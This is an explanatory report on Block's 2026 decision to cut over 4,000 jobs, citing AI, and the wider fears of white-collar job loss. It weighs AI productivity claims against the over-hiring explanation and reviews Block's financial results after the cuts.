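# Block's 2026 layoffs and the fear of mass white-collar job loss from AI

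## What happened in February and March 2026?

On 26 February 2026 the American payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI now let a much smaller staff do more, and predicted that most other companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Layoffs are common at technology companies, and Block had made two rounds in the previous two years, but this one was far larger and came while its business was growing. It also followed several widely read forecasts that month that AI would soon take office workers' jobs. Many commentators treated the announcement as the start of mass white-collar unemployment.

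### Block and its announcement

Dorsey, who had earlier co-founded Twitter, started the company with two partners in 2009. It was called Square until 2021, and its oldest business still uses that name. Square sells shops and restaurants card-payment equipment and software for running tills and payroll. Cash App is a phone app for sending, spending and saving money, with about 59 million monthly active accounts at the end of 2025. Afterpay lets shoppers pay for a purchase in instalments. Block also owns the music service Tidal and some bitcoin ventures, but Square and Cash App bring in nearly all of its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells).

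In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey told investors that the staff would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He gave employees the same figures in a note that he also posted publicly as @jack. Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to CryptoSlate, which took the number from the company's annual report. Some of the roughly 4,000 people affected were to leave at once, while others were to enter consultation, a process that labour law in many countries requires before an employer can make people redundant.

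In the same letter, Block reported that gross profit rose 24 percent from a year earlier to $2.87 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, with Cash App growing 33 percent and Square 7 percent. Block also raised its 2026 forecast to $12.20 billion of gross profit, up 18 percent, and $3.20 billion of adjusted operating income (its own measure of profit after running costs), up 54 percent. Dorsey told staff that the company was not in trouble and that one large cut would do less harm to morale and trust than repeated small ones.

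The severance terms came right after the numbers in the note. Departing employees in the United States would get 20 weeks' salary plus one week for each year of service. Their shares would keep vesting until the end of May, and they would get six months of health care, keep their work devices and receive $5,000 towards whatever they needed next. Staff elsewhere would get similar support, adjusted to local rules. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing that US regulators require from listed companies after important events, Block put the cost of the whole plan at $450 million to $500 million, which works out at somewhat over $100,000 for each person leaving. It expected the cuts to be substantially complete by the end of June.

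In a few lines of the shareholder letter, Dorsey predicted that the majority of companies would make "similar structural changes" within a year, writing, "I think most companies are late." Dorsey did not specify in the letter how large a cut would count as similar, so the forecast will be hard to judge when it comes due in late February 2027.

Investors welcomed the announcement. Block's shares had closed at $54.53 that Thursday, before the news, and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). They lost some of that gain on Friday. Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, reported that they were up nearly 18 percent around midday, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*, put the day's rise at nearly 14 percent.

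### What kind of unemployment people feared

The American labour force (everyone who is working or looking for work) is about 170 million people. If all 4,000 people who left Block had stayed jobless, the national unemployment rate would have risen by about two thousandths of a percentage point. People feared that thousands of other employers would make similar cuts, leaving large numbers of white-collar workers without jobs.

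The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, so white-collar work could shrink quite a lot without moving the rate much if the people who lost it took worse jobs or gave up looking. Lichtenberg interviewed Nicole James, a former head of content at an animation studio that laid off half its staff in 2023 when it became an AI studio. James sent out hundreds of applications and ended up working in a shop, and therefore counts as employed. James also acknowledged that a slump in the entertainment business might be more to blame than AI.

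Economists distinguish cyclical from structural unemployment. Cyclical unemployment rises when spending falls and drops again when the economy recovers. A hotel, for example, lays off receptionists in a recession and hires again when guests return. Structural unemployment lasts because employers no longer need the work or the workers do not fit the available jobs. When newspapers began setting their pages by computer, typesetters lost their trade even at papers that were selling well, and no recovery brought it back. The distinction matters for policy because a central bank can fight a recession by cutting interest rates, which encourages spending, but more spending does little for workers like the typesetters.

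Structural unemployment in the United States has mostly affected factory workers and others without a degree. Many people saw Block's layoffs as an early case of it among well-paid, well-educated workers, because the company was cutting two-fifths of its staff while its sales and profits rose.

### The warnings that came first

Executives had been predicting large white-collar job losses from AI for most of a year. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the country. Angelo (2026) recalls both predictions in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* and describes the warnings of early 2026 as a renewal of them. Laks Ganapathi, founder of the investment research firm Unicus, told Lichtenberg that the firm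 had published a note in mid-January forecasting high unemployment and stubborn inflation into the second half of 2026, as companies rushed to rely on AI.

Many office workers already had reason to be gloomy. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), dated 12 February, reports that finance, insurance, information and professional and business services had been losing jobs since late 2022, even as their output grew. That decline began around the time ChatGPT was released, well before AI could do much office work unaided. The item lists both automation and the correction of pandemic-era over-hiring as causes.

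The software had changed since Amodei's warning. Over the winter of 2025–26, programmers began to hand entire tasks to AI agents. These are programs built on language models that carry out tasks of several steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one question at a time. The best-known example from that month comes from *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, would describe an app in plain English and leave the computer for four hours. The agent wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons to test it, and fixed what did not work before reporting that it was ready. A couple of months earlier, Shumer wrote, the same work had meant going back and forth with the AI and correcting it.

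On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two new models for this kind of work. Both companies also launched business agents that could do much of what firms pay specialised software companies for. Software shares fell so sharply that analysts called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's term for software sold by subscription. Shumer put the loss at $1 trillion of market value in a week.

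That same week, on 7 February, Fortune (2026) carried a report that Block was telling hundreds of employees during their annual reviews that they might lose their jobs, and that up to 10 percent of the staff was at risk. *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*, published by The Block, which is unrelated to the company, counted this as a third round of layoffs, after about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Within three weeks, the planned cut had grown to more than 40 percent of the staff.

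#### Shumer's essay, 9 February

Shumer's essay went up on 9 February, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*, and Fortune printed a shorter version two days later. By the end of the month it had 85 million views on X, according to Lichtenberg. The essay opens by comparing the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and everyone else thought them odd. Shumer argued that what had just happened to programmers would happen next in law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design and customer service. People building the systems gave a timetable of one to five years, and Shumer thought that "the capability for massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026, though the economy would take longer to feel it.

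The essay makes two main arguments, the first about how fast AI is improving. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of how long a task a model can finish unaided. That length was doubling every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase per year. The second argument is about where displaced workers can go. When machines took over factory work, workers could retrain for office jobs, and when online shopping hurt physical stores, there were jobs in warehouses and delivery. But AI, Shumer wrote, is "a general substitute for cognitive work" and is improving at everything at once, including whatever a displaced worker might retrain for. This is a claim about structural unemployment, though Shumer does not use the term, and if true it would matter more than anything else in the essay.

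The evidence is strongest for programming, where Shumer describes their own work. It is weaker for other fields, and for law Shumer relies on conversations with partners at large firms. An agent can test an app by running it, but there is no such quick test of a legal strategy or a diagnosis, so success in programming does not by itself establish that other fields will change at the same pace. Shumer is more careful than many of the people who shared the essay, and writes that work depending on trust, physical presence, a licence or heavy regulation will change more slowly. Shumer also sells AI products, which gives some readers a reason to doubt the essay and others a reason to think Shumer knows the tools well.

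Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier replied on 20 February in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026). They accept that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but call the tone and the rest of the conclusions irresponsible.

#### Suleyman and Yang, 11 and 16 February

February's most quoted deadline for AI automation came from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in an interview that the Financial Times published on Wednesday 11 February, according to ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports that he expected AI to perform at a human level on most professional tasks. He said of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks" would be "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months, which means between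 February and August 2027. The prediction is about tasks. A lawyer whose contracts are drafted by AI still has clients to advise and documents to sign, and a firm may keep that lawyer on, or keep one where it used to keep three. Headlines soon presented the forecast as one about jobs, and a sceptical column from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) still described it that way in May.

Some evidence at the time pointed the other way, though part of it was already dated. Angelo countered Suleyman's forecast with a 2025 Thomson Reuters report, which found lawyers, accountants and auditors using AI for limited tasks with modest gains, and a METR experiment in which AI tools made software developers take about 20 percent longer. METR used tools from early 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about the later agents that alarmed Shumer. The findings on adoption hold up better. Angelo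 later cited a 2025 McKinsey report in which nearly two-thirds of firms had not yet expanded their use of AI beyond trials. Because companies are slow to adopt AI, a forecast about what it can do in 18 months might come true while a forecast about employment over the same period fails.

Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of a universal basic income, went further than Suleyman and wrote directly about job losses. In *The End of the Office*, he predicted that automation would put millions of white-collar workers out of work in the next 12 to 18 months and cut the country's roughly 70 million white-collar jobs by 20 to 50 percent over several years. Market Realist's *Andrew Yang predicts millions of Americans could lose their jobs* (2026) dates the post to Monday 16 February. Yang's range means 14 to 35 million people. If none of them found other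 work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 8 to 20 percentage points, though Yang expected many to settle for part-time or much worse-paid jobs, which would make the rise smaller.

Yang also argued that once one company cut staff, its competitors would have to follow, because investors would reward companies that did and punish those that did not. His post quotes an unnamed chief executive of a listed technology company who was firing 15 percent of the workforce and planned to fire another 20 percent in two years and 20 percent more two years after that. Together, these cuts would remove about 46 percent of the staff over four years. Ten days after the post, Block cut nearly as large a proportion of its staff at once, and its share price jumped. Yang expected the damage to spread to people who had never worked in an office, such as dry cleaners and hairdressers, as their customers spent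 less. This would add cyclical unemployment to the structural unemployment from the original layoffs.

### The last week of February, and March

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, which publishes a popular financial newsletter, posted an imagined history of a 2028 crash in which AI agents replace well-paid staff and unemployment rises above 10 percent. The Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points, or 1.66 percent, the next day, with software companies among the worst hit. Over the next few days, banks and economists explained why they thought the post's economics were unsound. Block announced its layoffs that Thursday, 26 February.

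Block's layoffs do not appear to have been a response to the panic, because the decision predated the Citrini post. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, according to Dorsey, the layoffs went from idea to execution in about three weeks. The idea therefore dates from the first week of February, around the release of the new coding models and before Shumer's essay.

Reactions to Block's layoffs followed the month's earlier arguments. Shumer called Block one of the first major examples of AI driving layoffs, "but certainly not the last". Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management, quoted by Kurtenbach, thought Dorsey's candour was what was new. Other large employers had cut tens of thousands of jobs in recent months, and some had played down any link with AI. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Angelo that the evidence for 2025 had been ambiguous, but that AI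 capabilities had since advanced quickly and this "may be the beginning of a new trend". He reasoned, much as Yang had, that once a few companies start, competition may push others to follow.

By 1 March, people were also arguing about whether AI was the real reason for the cuts. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes both real fear of job losses on an unprecedented scale and suspicion that companies were using that fear to disguise ordinary cost-cutting. Critics use "AI-washing" to mean blaming AI for cuts made mainly for other reasons.

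The alarm continued on 6 March, when Fortune ran a story on an Anthropic study of which jobs AI could replace. Its headline called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" absolutely possible. In an interview that Fortune (2026) published the same day, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, rejected the charge that AI was a convenient label for undoing years of over-hiring and told doubters to look at the company's figures.

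## Did AI make 4,000 jobs at Block unnecessary?

Dorsey and Ahuja said AI had made Block's employees so productive that the company could get by with 6,000 of them. Critics replied that Block had hired far too many people during the pandemic, had already been shrinking for two years, and was now citing AI as a more flattering reason for further cuts. Both sides could be partly right, since an overstaffed company may also get good use out of AI.

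### What Block said its AI could do

The company's case begins with goose, Block's in-house AI agent, which can draft emails or run routine processes for employees. *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that goose had been in use at the company for about 18 months by March 2026. Block has also published goose's code, so other companies can try it.

The one measurement Block gave of how such tools had affected productivity covers only programmers. In the prepared remarks for Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, Ahuja reported a rise of more than 40 percent since September 2025 in "production code shipped per engineer", meaning the amount of code the average engineer delivered for products customers use. Ahuja did not say how Block counted the code (by lines or by completed changes, for example), how much of the rise was due to AI, or whether the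 new code had more faults. A count of lines could overstate the gain, because an agent can easily write 500 lines where a good engineer would have written 100, and someone still has to check them.

Even if AI caused the whole 40 percent gain, that is too little to explain the cut. When a staff of 10,205 shrinks to 6,000, each remaining person has to do 70 percent more to keep total output the same. A 40 percent gain would have let Block cut about 2,900 jobs, leaving about 7,300 people. That assumes everyone gained as much as the engineers, but the company gave no productivity figures for customer support, sales, compliance or any other work. Neither the shareholder letter nor the prepared remarks break the cuts down by type of job.

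Dorsey was also counting on future gains and told investors that the tools were improving faster every week. Ahuja was more guarded on the same call. She said that some of Block's automation projects were nearly complete and others were at an earlier stage, and that the long-term effect would depend on how carefully the company implemented them.

Ahuja's other example was a risk underwriting model, the kind of program a lender uses to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Building one had previously taken a full quarter, but a team using the new tools finished it in "a fraction of the time". Estrada's report of the example doesn't give the number of days or people involved, or compare the new model's accuracy with that of older ones. The example is good evidence that the tools could speed up demanding work, but it is hard to infer a number of jobs from it, because a payments company does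 many things besides building models, and one that can build them faster may build more of them.

In the same interview, Ahuja acknowledged that the people who stayed would have more work in the near term. AI had evidently not yet taken over everything their departing colleagues did.

### Gross profit per employee

Estrada reports that Ahuja meant gross profit per employee when she told doubters to "look at the data". This figure was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The table shows these figures alongside staff numbers. The 2019 staff number comes from Zee Business' *Amid AI-linked Block layoffs, Jack Dorsey on why headcount grew explosively*, and the 2024 number comes from NDTV.

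| Year | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | about 3,900 | about $500,000 |
| Peak, around 2023 | about 13,000 | about $500,000 |
| 2024 | about 11,300 | about $750,000 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | about $1 million |
| 2026 (plan) | just under 6,000 | about $2 million |

The last doubling of gross profit per employee is mostly a result of the layoffs. Block forecast that gross profit would grow 18%, from $10.36 billion in 2025 to $12.20 billion in 2026, and planned to cut its staff from 10,205 at the end of 2025 to 6,000. Had it kept everyone and still made $12.20 billion, gross profit per employee would have risen only to about $1.2 million, instead of about $2 million.

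So the $2 million target cannot justify the cut. If a bakery with ten workers dismisses five and forecasts the same profit as before, its planned profit per worker doubles, whether or not the remaining five can bake enough bread. Block's full-year figure is also inflated because people who left during the first half of 2026 helped earn that year's profit but are not counted in the 6,000.

Block was in effect claiming that its gross profit would hold up without the 4,000 jobs. On the day of the cut, it raised its forecast for gross profit growth in 2026 from 17 percent to 18 percent. The forecast was reasonable, but a payments company earns much of each year's profit from products it built in earlier years. If Block had cut too deeply, the damage might take a year or more to affect gross profit.

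Ahuja's better evidence was the rise in gross profit per employee from $500,000 to $1 million, which had already happened. Part of that rise also came from having fewer employees. In 2025 gross profit grew 17 percent while the staff shrank by about 10 percent, so the smaller staff accounts for roughly two-fifths of that year's improvement. The 931 layoffs of March 2025, which Dorsey had told employees were not about AI, were large enough to account for most of the reduction in staff.

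Much of the rest came from lending. Block's gross profit in the fourth quarter of 2025 was $561 million higher than a year earlier. Financial services contributed $384 million of that increase, mainly through loans to Cash App users. The volume of loans through Cash App Borrow, which lends people money until payday, more than tripled. Block counts loan losses as an operating expense, so they do not reduce gross profit, and its losses on loans and other transactions more than doubled over the same period. A company can therefore raise its gross profit per employee by lending more money. AI may have helped Block choose the borrowers, but Ahuja's figures cannot show how much.

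Gross profit per employee also leaves out what a company spends on AI in place of people. *Block CFO Defends Job Cuts Due to AI Adaptation* (Morgan, 2026) quotes Ahuja telling a conference on 24 March that Block could reinvest its productivity gains in AI infrastructure, in employees who use AI well, and in tokens, the units of text by which AI developers charge. Spending on AI can be large. Josh Bersin, an analyst of the human-resources business, estimates in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* that replacing an outsourced call-centre worker who costs $35,000 a year takes $15,000 to $20,000 of AI a year. If Block dismissed an engineer and spent the entire salary on tokens, its gross profit per employee would still rise.

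### The over-hiring explanation

Block's staff more than tripled in three years, from about 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022. In a post reported by Zee Business, an X user argued that the layoffs undid less than half of a pandemic hiring binge and had more to do with Dorsey's poor management than with AI taking jobs.

Block had been trying to shrink for more than two years. It set a cap of 12,000 employees in November 2023 and cut jobs in 2024 to reduce duplication, according to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*. In July 2024, Dorsey announced a reorganisation to break down the barriers between Block's businesses and warned staff that it might feel disruptive, according to *Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg* (Hays, 2024). By November, Block was planning more layoffs, according to two employees cited in *Jack Dorsey’s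 Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal* (Hays, 2024).

Block laid off 931 people in March 2025. Payments Dive reports that it dismissed 460 for poor performance and 391 because its strategy had changed, and removed 80 managers to flatten the hierarchy. It also closed 748 vacancies. In the email announcing the cuts, Dorsey wrote that none of them were about hitting a financial target or "replacing folks with AI". Employees had been using goose, Block's AI agent, for about six months by then.

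By the end of 2025, Block's staff had fallen by more than a fifth from its peak. In early February 2026, news came that Block might cut up to 10 percent more. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described this as part of the overhaul that had begun in 2024. *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (Bloomberg, 2026) adds that the share price had lagged during these years, which gave management a reason to cut costs regardless of what AI could do.

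Dorsey conceded part of the criticism within hours of the announcement, writing on X that Block had over-hired because he "incorrectly built 2 separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App. The technology writer Om Malik took this as a confession. Malik (2026) agreed that AI was changing how companies work, but he argued that it was also a convenient story for technology companies that had hired carelessly while money was cheap, and that Block was a prime example.

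Dorsey disputed that over-hiring explained the layoffs. He said he had corrected the double structure in 2024, and that the criticism "misses all the complexity" of a company that had since moved into lending, banking and instalment payments. According to Coinlive's account of his post, the goal was more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, four times the roughly $500,000 Block had made from 2019 to 2024. But Ahuja put the 2024 figure at $750,000, which is closer to what Block's accounts show, since about $8.9 billion of gross profit divided among 11,300 people is nearly $800,000 each.

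Duplication can help explain why Block cut 4,000 jobs in 2026 only if Dorsey had not fixed it by mid-2024. It may have persisted, because an executive can merge two reporting lines and still have two sets of people doing similar work. Block had about 11,300 employees at the end of 2024, and Mascarenhas and Mason wrote in February 2026 that the company was still trying to integrate Cash App with Square.

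The critics' numbers also have a weakness, because they don't account for how much the business grew. By Ahuja's figures, gross profit grew as fast as the staff during the hiring boom and much faster afterwards. In 2025 Block made more than five times its 2019 gross profit with about 2.6 times the people, so by this measure it was already leaner than before the pandemic.

Arguably, Block should have been leaner still. Software companies usually need fewer extra people as they grow, because an app that serves 30 million customers can serve 60 million without twice the programmers. Josh Bersin compares Block with Visa, Mastercard and Shopify and finds that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, is less than half of theirs. He suspects that the AI announcement was really a push for efficiency. Block's bitcoin business weakens this comparison, because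 it supplied about 35 percent of the company's revenue in 2025 but only 4 percent of its gross profit. Without bitcoin, Block's gross margin rises from 43 to about 63 percent.

### How Dorsey later explained the decision

In April, *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reported on a podcast interview in which Dorsey described how Block decided how many jobs to cut. He and the other leaders asked what "minimal number of people" they would need to keep the service running, then how many to comply with regulators, and finally how many to deliver the growth they had promised investors and rebuild the company around AI. They allowed for some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, "which we did", Dorsey said. Ahuja had told Estrada that there was no target percentage, and that managers built their plans from the bottom up around very similar priorities.

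An exercise like this shows how many people a company can do without, whatever the reason. If Block had employed 2,000 people with little to do, they would have been counted as unnecessary with or without AI. Dorsey's description therefore fits the over-hiring explanation about as well as his own.

The accounts also differ on timing. Ahuja called the cut the result of "a two-year journey", while Dorsey said it took three weeks. According to Burleigh, the turning point came over the Christmas holidays, when Block's leaders tried new AI tools and saw how much more powerful models such as Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 were. But those two models came out in February, so unless Block had early access, its leaders must have been using older ones at Christmas. Most of this would be consistent if they changed their minds gradually over the winter and the February releases then confirmed their view.

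Since then Dorsey has emphasized management more. He and Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist on Block's board, wrote a note arguing that AI lets companies abandon the chain of command they inherited from the Roman army. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish report from 5 December, reports that he attributed the layoffs to a chain of command that slowed down information and to a model with fewer bosses. Middle managers spend much of the week passing information from one group to another, and software that can read everyone's code, messages and documents could plausibly do some of that.

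Dorsey's original note to staff mentioned "smaller and flatter teams" together with AI tools, so flattening was not purely an afterthought. But he was already flattening the company in March 2025, when he wanted at most four levels below its inner core and said that AI was not the reason. Removing managers also cannot account for most of the cut. If Block had one manager for every six other employees, it had about 1,500 managers, and dismissing them all would have accounted for little more than a third of the jobs it eliminated.

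### What employees said

Josh Bersin says Business Insider interviewed seven employees after the announcement, and none was clear how the change to an AI-based company would work. Before the layoffs, staff had been taking up AI tools with some optimism, though a few worried about losing their jobs to them, according to Briefly's summary of a Business Insider report. When Dorsey explained the decision to the remaining staff on a video call, some responded with thumbs-down and crying-laughing emojis.

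Naoko Takeda kept her job and then resigned. HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off* quotes her LinkedIn post, in which she wrote that managers had told staff to use AI as much as possible, but that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity from AI", nowhere near enough to justify losing half the company and its knowledge. About 70 percent of the people on her own and neighbouring teams were leaving, and only she and someone who had started three days earlier remained on her immediate team. She wrote that Block offered those who stayed much higher pay to clean up after the leadership's decision.

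Debbie O'Brien, who worked on goose from Mallorca, had a more favourable view of the technology. She had joined Block only weeks before she was laid off. Estrada (2026), in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*, recounts a video in which O'Brien described the team as working at the leading edge. The team had built automations that produced release notes and videos within minutes, and others that let people order food through ChatGPT and pay through Block. O'Brien's job was to help developers adopt such tools. She did not say that an agent had taken over this work, so the headline goes further than her account. She described the layoffs as a decision about risk and survival that other companies might soon face.

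Takeda's post is firsthand evidence against the company's claim, but it comes from one angry person on one team, and AI may have helped other teams more. O'Brien's account supports Block's claims about what the tools could do. Neither describes AI taking over the jobs of the people who left.

### AI or over-hiring?

The change of plan in February is the best evidence that AI mattered. Block's past over-hiring cannot explain why the planned cut grew from up to 10 percent of staff to two-fifths in the three weeks before 26 February, because the over-hiring had not changed in that time. The release of new coding models fits the change well. The recent hires also support this, since a company that had long intended to cut so many people is unlikely to have recruited O'Brien a few weeks before the layoffs, or Takeda's colleague in the same week.

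But the market had changed by then as well as the models. Software shares had crashed, and investors were asking which companies AI would ruin. For a chief executive who wanted deep cuts for older reasons, it was a better time to announce them than a year earlier. The timing alone therefore can't rule out this kind of AI-washing.

Past overstaffing and productivity gains from AI together come close to explaining the size of the cuts, but only on generous assumptions. If Block would have dismissed the 10 percent of staff at risk in early February anyway, and AI made everyone else 40 percent more productive, the company would have needed about 6,600 people. If only the engineers had become that much more productive, and they were half the staff, it would have needed about 7,900. Neither past overstaffing nor proven gains from AI would then explain nearly 1,900 of the job cuts, which would be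 a bet that the tools would soon improve. Brett Horn, an analyst at Morningstar, also called the decision a bet when Block announced it and told clients that its long-term effect was uncertain, Estrada reports.

AI probably explains why Block cut so many people at once, and years of expansion and reorganisation made the cuts easier. Block has not shown that AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people in February 2026. Dorsey said in August that the company was shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*), but a company that had cut thousands of surplus employees might say the same. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know which jobs Block eliminated and whether AI agents, the remaining staff or nobody now does that work.

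## How has Block done with a smaller staff?

Block has beaten its own forecasts in all three quarters it has reported since announcing the layoffs. Profit before exceptional costs has risen sharply. The smaller payroll may explain about half of the latest increase, and the rest came from growth in the business, including a lending boom that began before the cut. In November Block began another round of layoffs, although Dorsey had argued in February for one large cut instead of several.

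### Results since the cut

The table starts with the last quarter before the layoffs. Adjusted operating income is operating income without severance, legal claims and a few other costs that Block treats as exceptional. The figures up to June come from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and those for the third quarter come from International Business Times' *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat* (2026).

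| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income | Ordinary operating income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $588 million | $485 million |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | $728 million | loss of $172 million |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $864 million | $447 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $923 million | $428 million |

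In May Block (2026) raised its February forecast for gross profit growth in 2026 from 18 percent to 19 percent. It raised its gross profit forecast again to $12.51 billion in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026), and to $12.63 billion, or 22 percent growth, in November. If the company now has about 6,000 employees, the November forecast amounts to $2.1 million per employee, slightly above Dorsey's target.

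However, growth has been slowing since the spring. Block forecasts $3.32 billion for the fourth quarter, about 16 percent more than a year earlier (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Some slowdown was likely with any number of staff, because the comparison is now with late 2025, when Block's lending had already risen sharply.

### Severance and legal costs

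Adjusted operating income rose 92 percent in the third quarter, but ordinary operating income rose only 5 percent. Severance explains little of that gap. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that restructuring charges for the February layoffs had reached $495 million by the end of September, near the top of the range Block had predicted. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives the same total for the first half of the year, so the third quarter seems to have added almost nothing. Block expects the layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, which would cover the charges in about seven months.

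Legal claims have cost Block more than the layoffs. Block recorded about $1.5 billion of "contingencies, restructuring and other charges" over the first nine months of 2026, at most a third of it from the layoffs. In the third quarter these charges were $435 million, most of it money set aside for legal claims, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

On 17 November Block agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, subject to court approval. secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026) reports that the shareholders sued in January 2025 on behalf of people who bought shares between February 2020 and August 2024. Because the dispute is much older than the layoffs, adjusted operating income is the better guide to how the smaller company is doing, even though it makes Block look better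 by leaving out real costs.

Net income, the profit left after interest, tax and all other items, is even less useful because it moves with the price of bitcoin. It fell from $538 million to $89 million in the second quarter, when Block recorded an $88 million loss on its bitcoin holdings, compared with a $212 million gain a year earlier. In the third quarter it rose to $566 million, helped by a $230 million bitcoin gain.

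### How much came from the smaller payroll?

Block's adjusted operating income in the second quarter was $314 million higher than a year earlier. The next table shows where the increase came from, based on Block's accounts, with a minus sign where lower earnings or higher costs reduced profit. The items add up to slightly more than $314 million because of rounding.

| Change from Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | Effect on adjusted operating income |
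| --- | --- |
| Gross profit from payments, cards, instalment plans and software | +$275 million |
| Gross profit from financial services, mainly lending | +$387 million |
| Gross profit from bitcoin | −$33 million |
| Losses on loans and other transactions | −$291 million |
| Product development costs | +$111 million |
| Sales and marketing costs | −$116 million |
| General and administrative costs | −$18 million |
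| **Total** | **+$314 million** |

The clearest saving from the layoffs is $111 million in product development, which Block attributes to lower staff costs after February. That is about half of the $200 million to $225 million a quarter that a yearly saving of $800 million to $900 million would bring. The other half was presumably in departments such as sales and administration, where higher spending on other things hid it. Marketing for Cash App, for example, cost 28 percent more than a year earlier.

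Financial services produced the largest gain in gross profit, but higher losses offset three-quarters of it, leaving $96 million. That figure somewhat understates what lending earned, because the losses also include fraud and missed instalments on Afterpay purchases, and Block counts its Afterpay earnings under payments. Even so, 24/7 Wall St. overstates lending's role by attributing the third quarter's jump in adjusted operating income "almost entirely" to Cash App's lending. Lending did supply most of the second quarter's growth in gross profit, but that is before loan losses are deducted.

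The savings from the layoffs show up more clearly in the third quarter. Gross profit was about $578 million higher than a year earlier, and losses on loans and other transactions were about $238 million higher. Since adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, Block's other running costs must have fallen by about $100 million in total. If the layoffs were by then saving $200 million to $225 million a quarter, they account for roughly half of the increase in adjusted operating income. This estimate depends on Block's own projection of the savings.

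Costs have fallen much less than the number of staff. Product development spending was down 16 percent in the second quarter and 11 percent in the third, after Block cut its workforce by more than 40 percent. This may be partly because the budget covers more than salaries. But share-based pay, which goes only to people, also fell just 14 percent in the second quarter. That fits Naoko Takeda's account that Block offered much higher pay to those who stayed, though it could also be because the people who left had held fewer shares than their colleagues.

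### The lending boom

Cash App's lending was already growing quickly before the layoffs. In the fourth quarter of 2025, its consumer loans were 69 percent higher than a year earlier. Year-over-year growth rose to 82 percent in the first quarter of 2026, then slowed to 59 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third, when loans reached $19 billion. Most of the growth came from Cash App Borrow.

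A business like this can grow without many more employees. Block uses software to decide who may borrow and how much, and lending a customer $200 instead of $100 takes no more staff time. Lending more does require more capital, and Block calculates that it put $1.8 billion into expanding its lending in the year to June.

The losses have grown faster than the lending. They reached $585 million in the second quarter, up 99 percent, and $602 million in the third, up 66 percent. For every $100 that Block lent to consumers, it recorded losses of about $2.50 in the second quarter of 2025 and $3.10 a year later, though these figures again include fraud. Block says loss rates on Borrow remain healthy and expects the growth in losses to slow. Ahuja told Shaju and Srivastava that repayment rates were strong.

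The layoffs can't have started this rise in losses, which had already more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025. But the rise does affect how much we can conclude from the year's profits. Block expanded its lending while American consumers were spending freely, and borrowers who repay on time now may not in a recession. Block could cut its lending quickly, since many of its loans last only six weeks, but that would also remove much of its recent growth.

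### Customers and products

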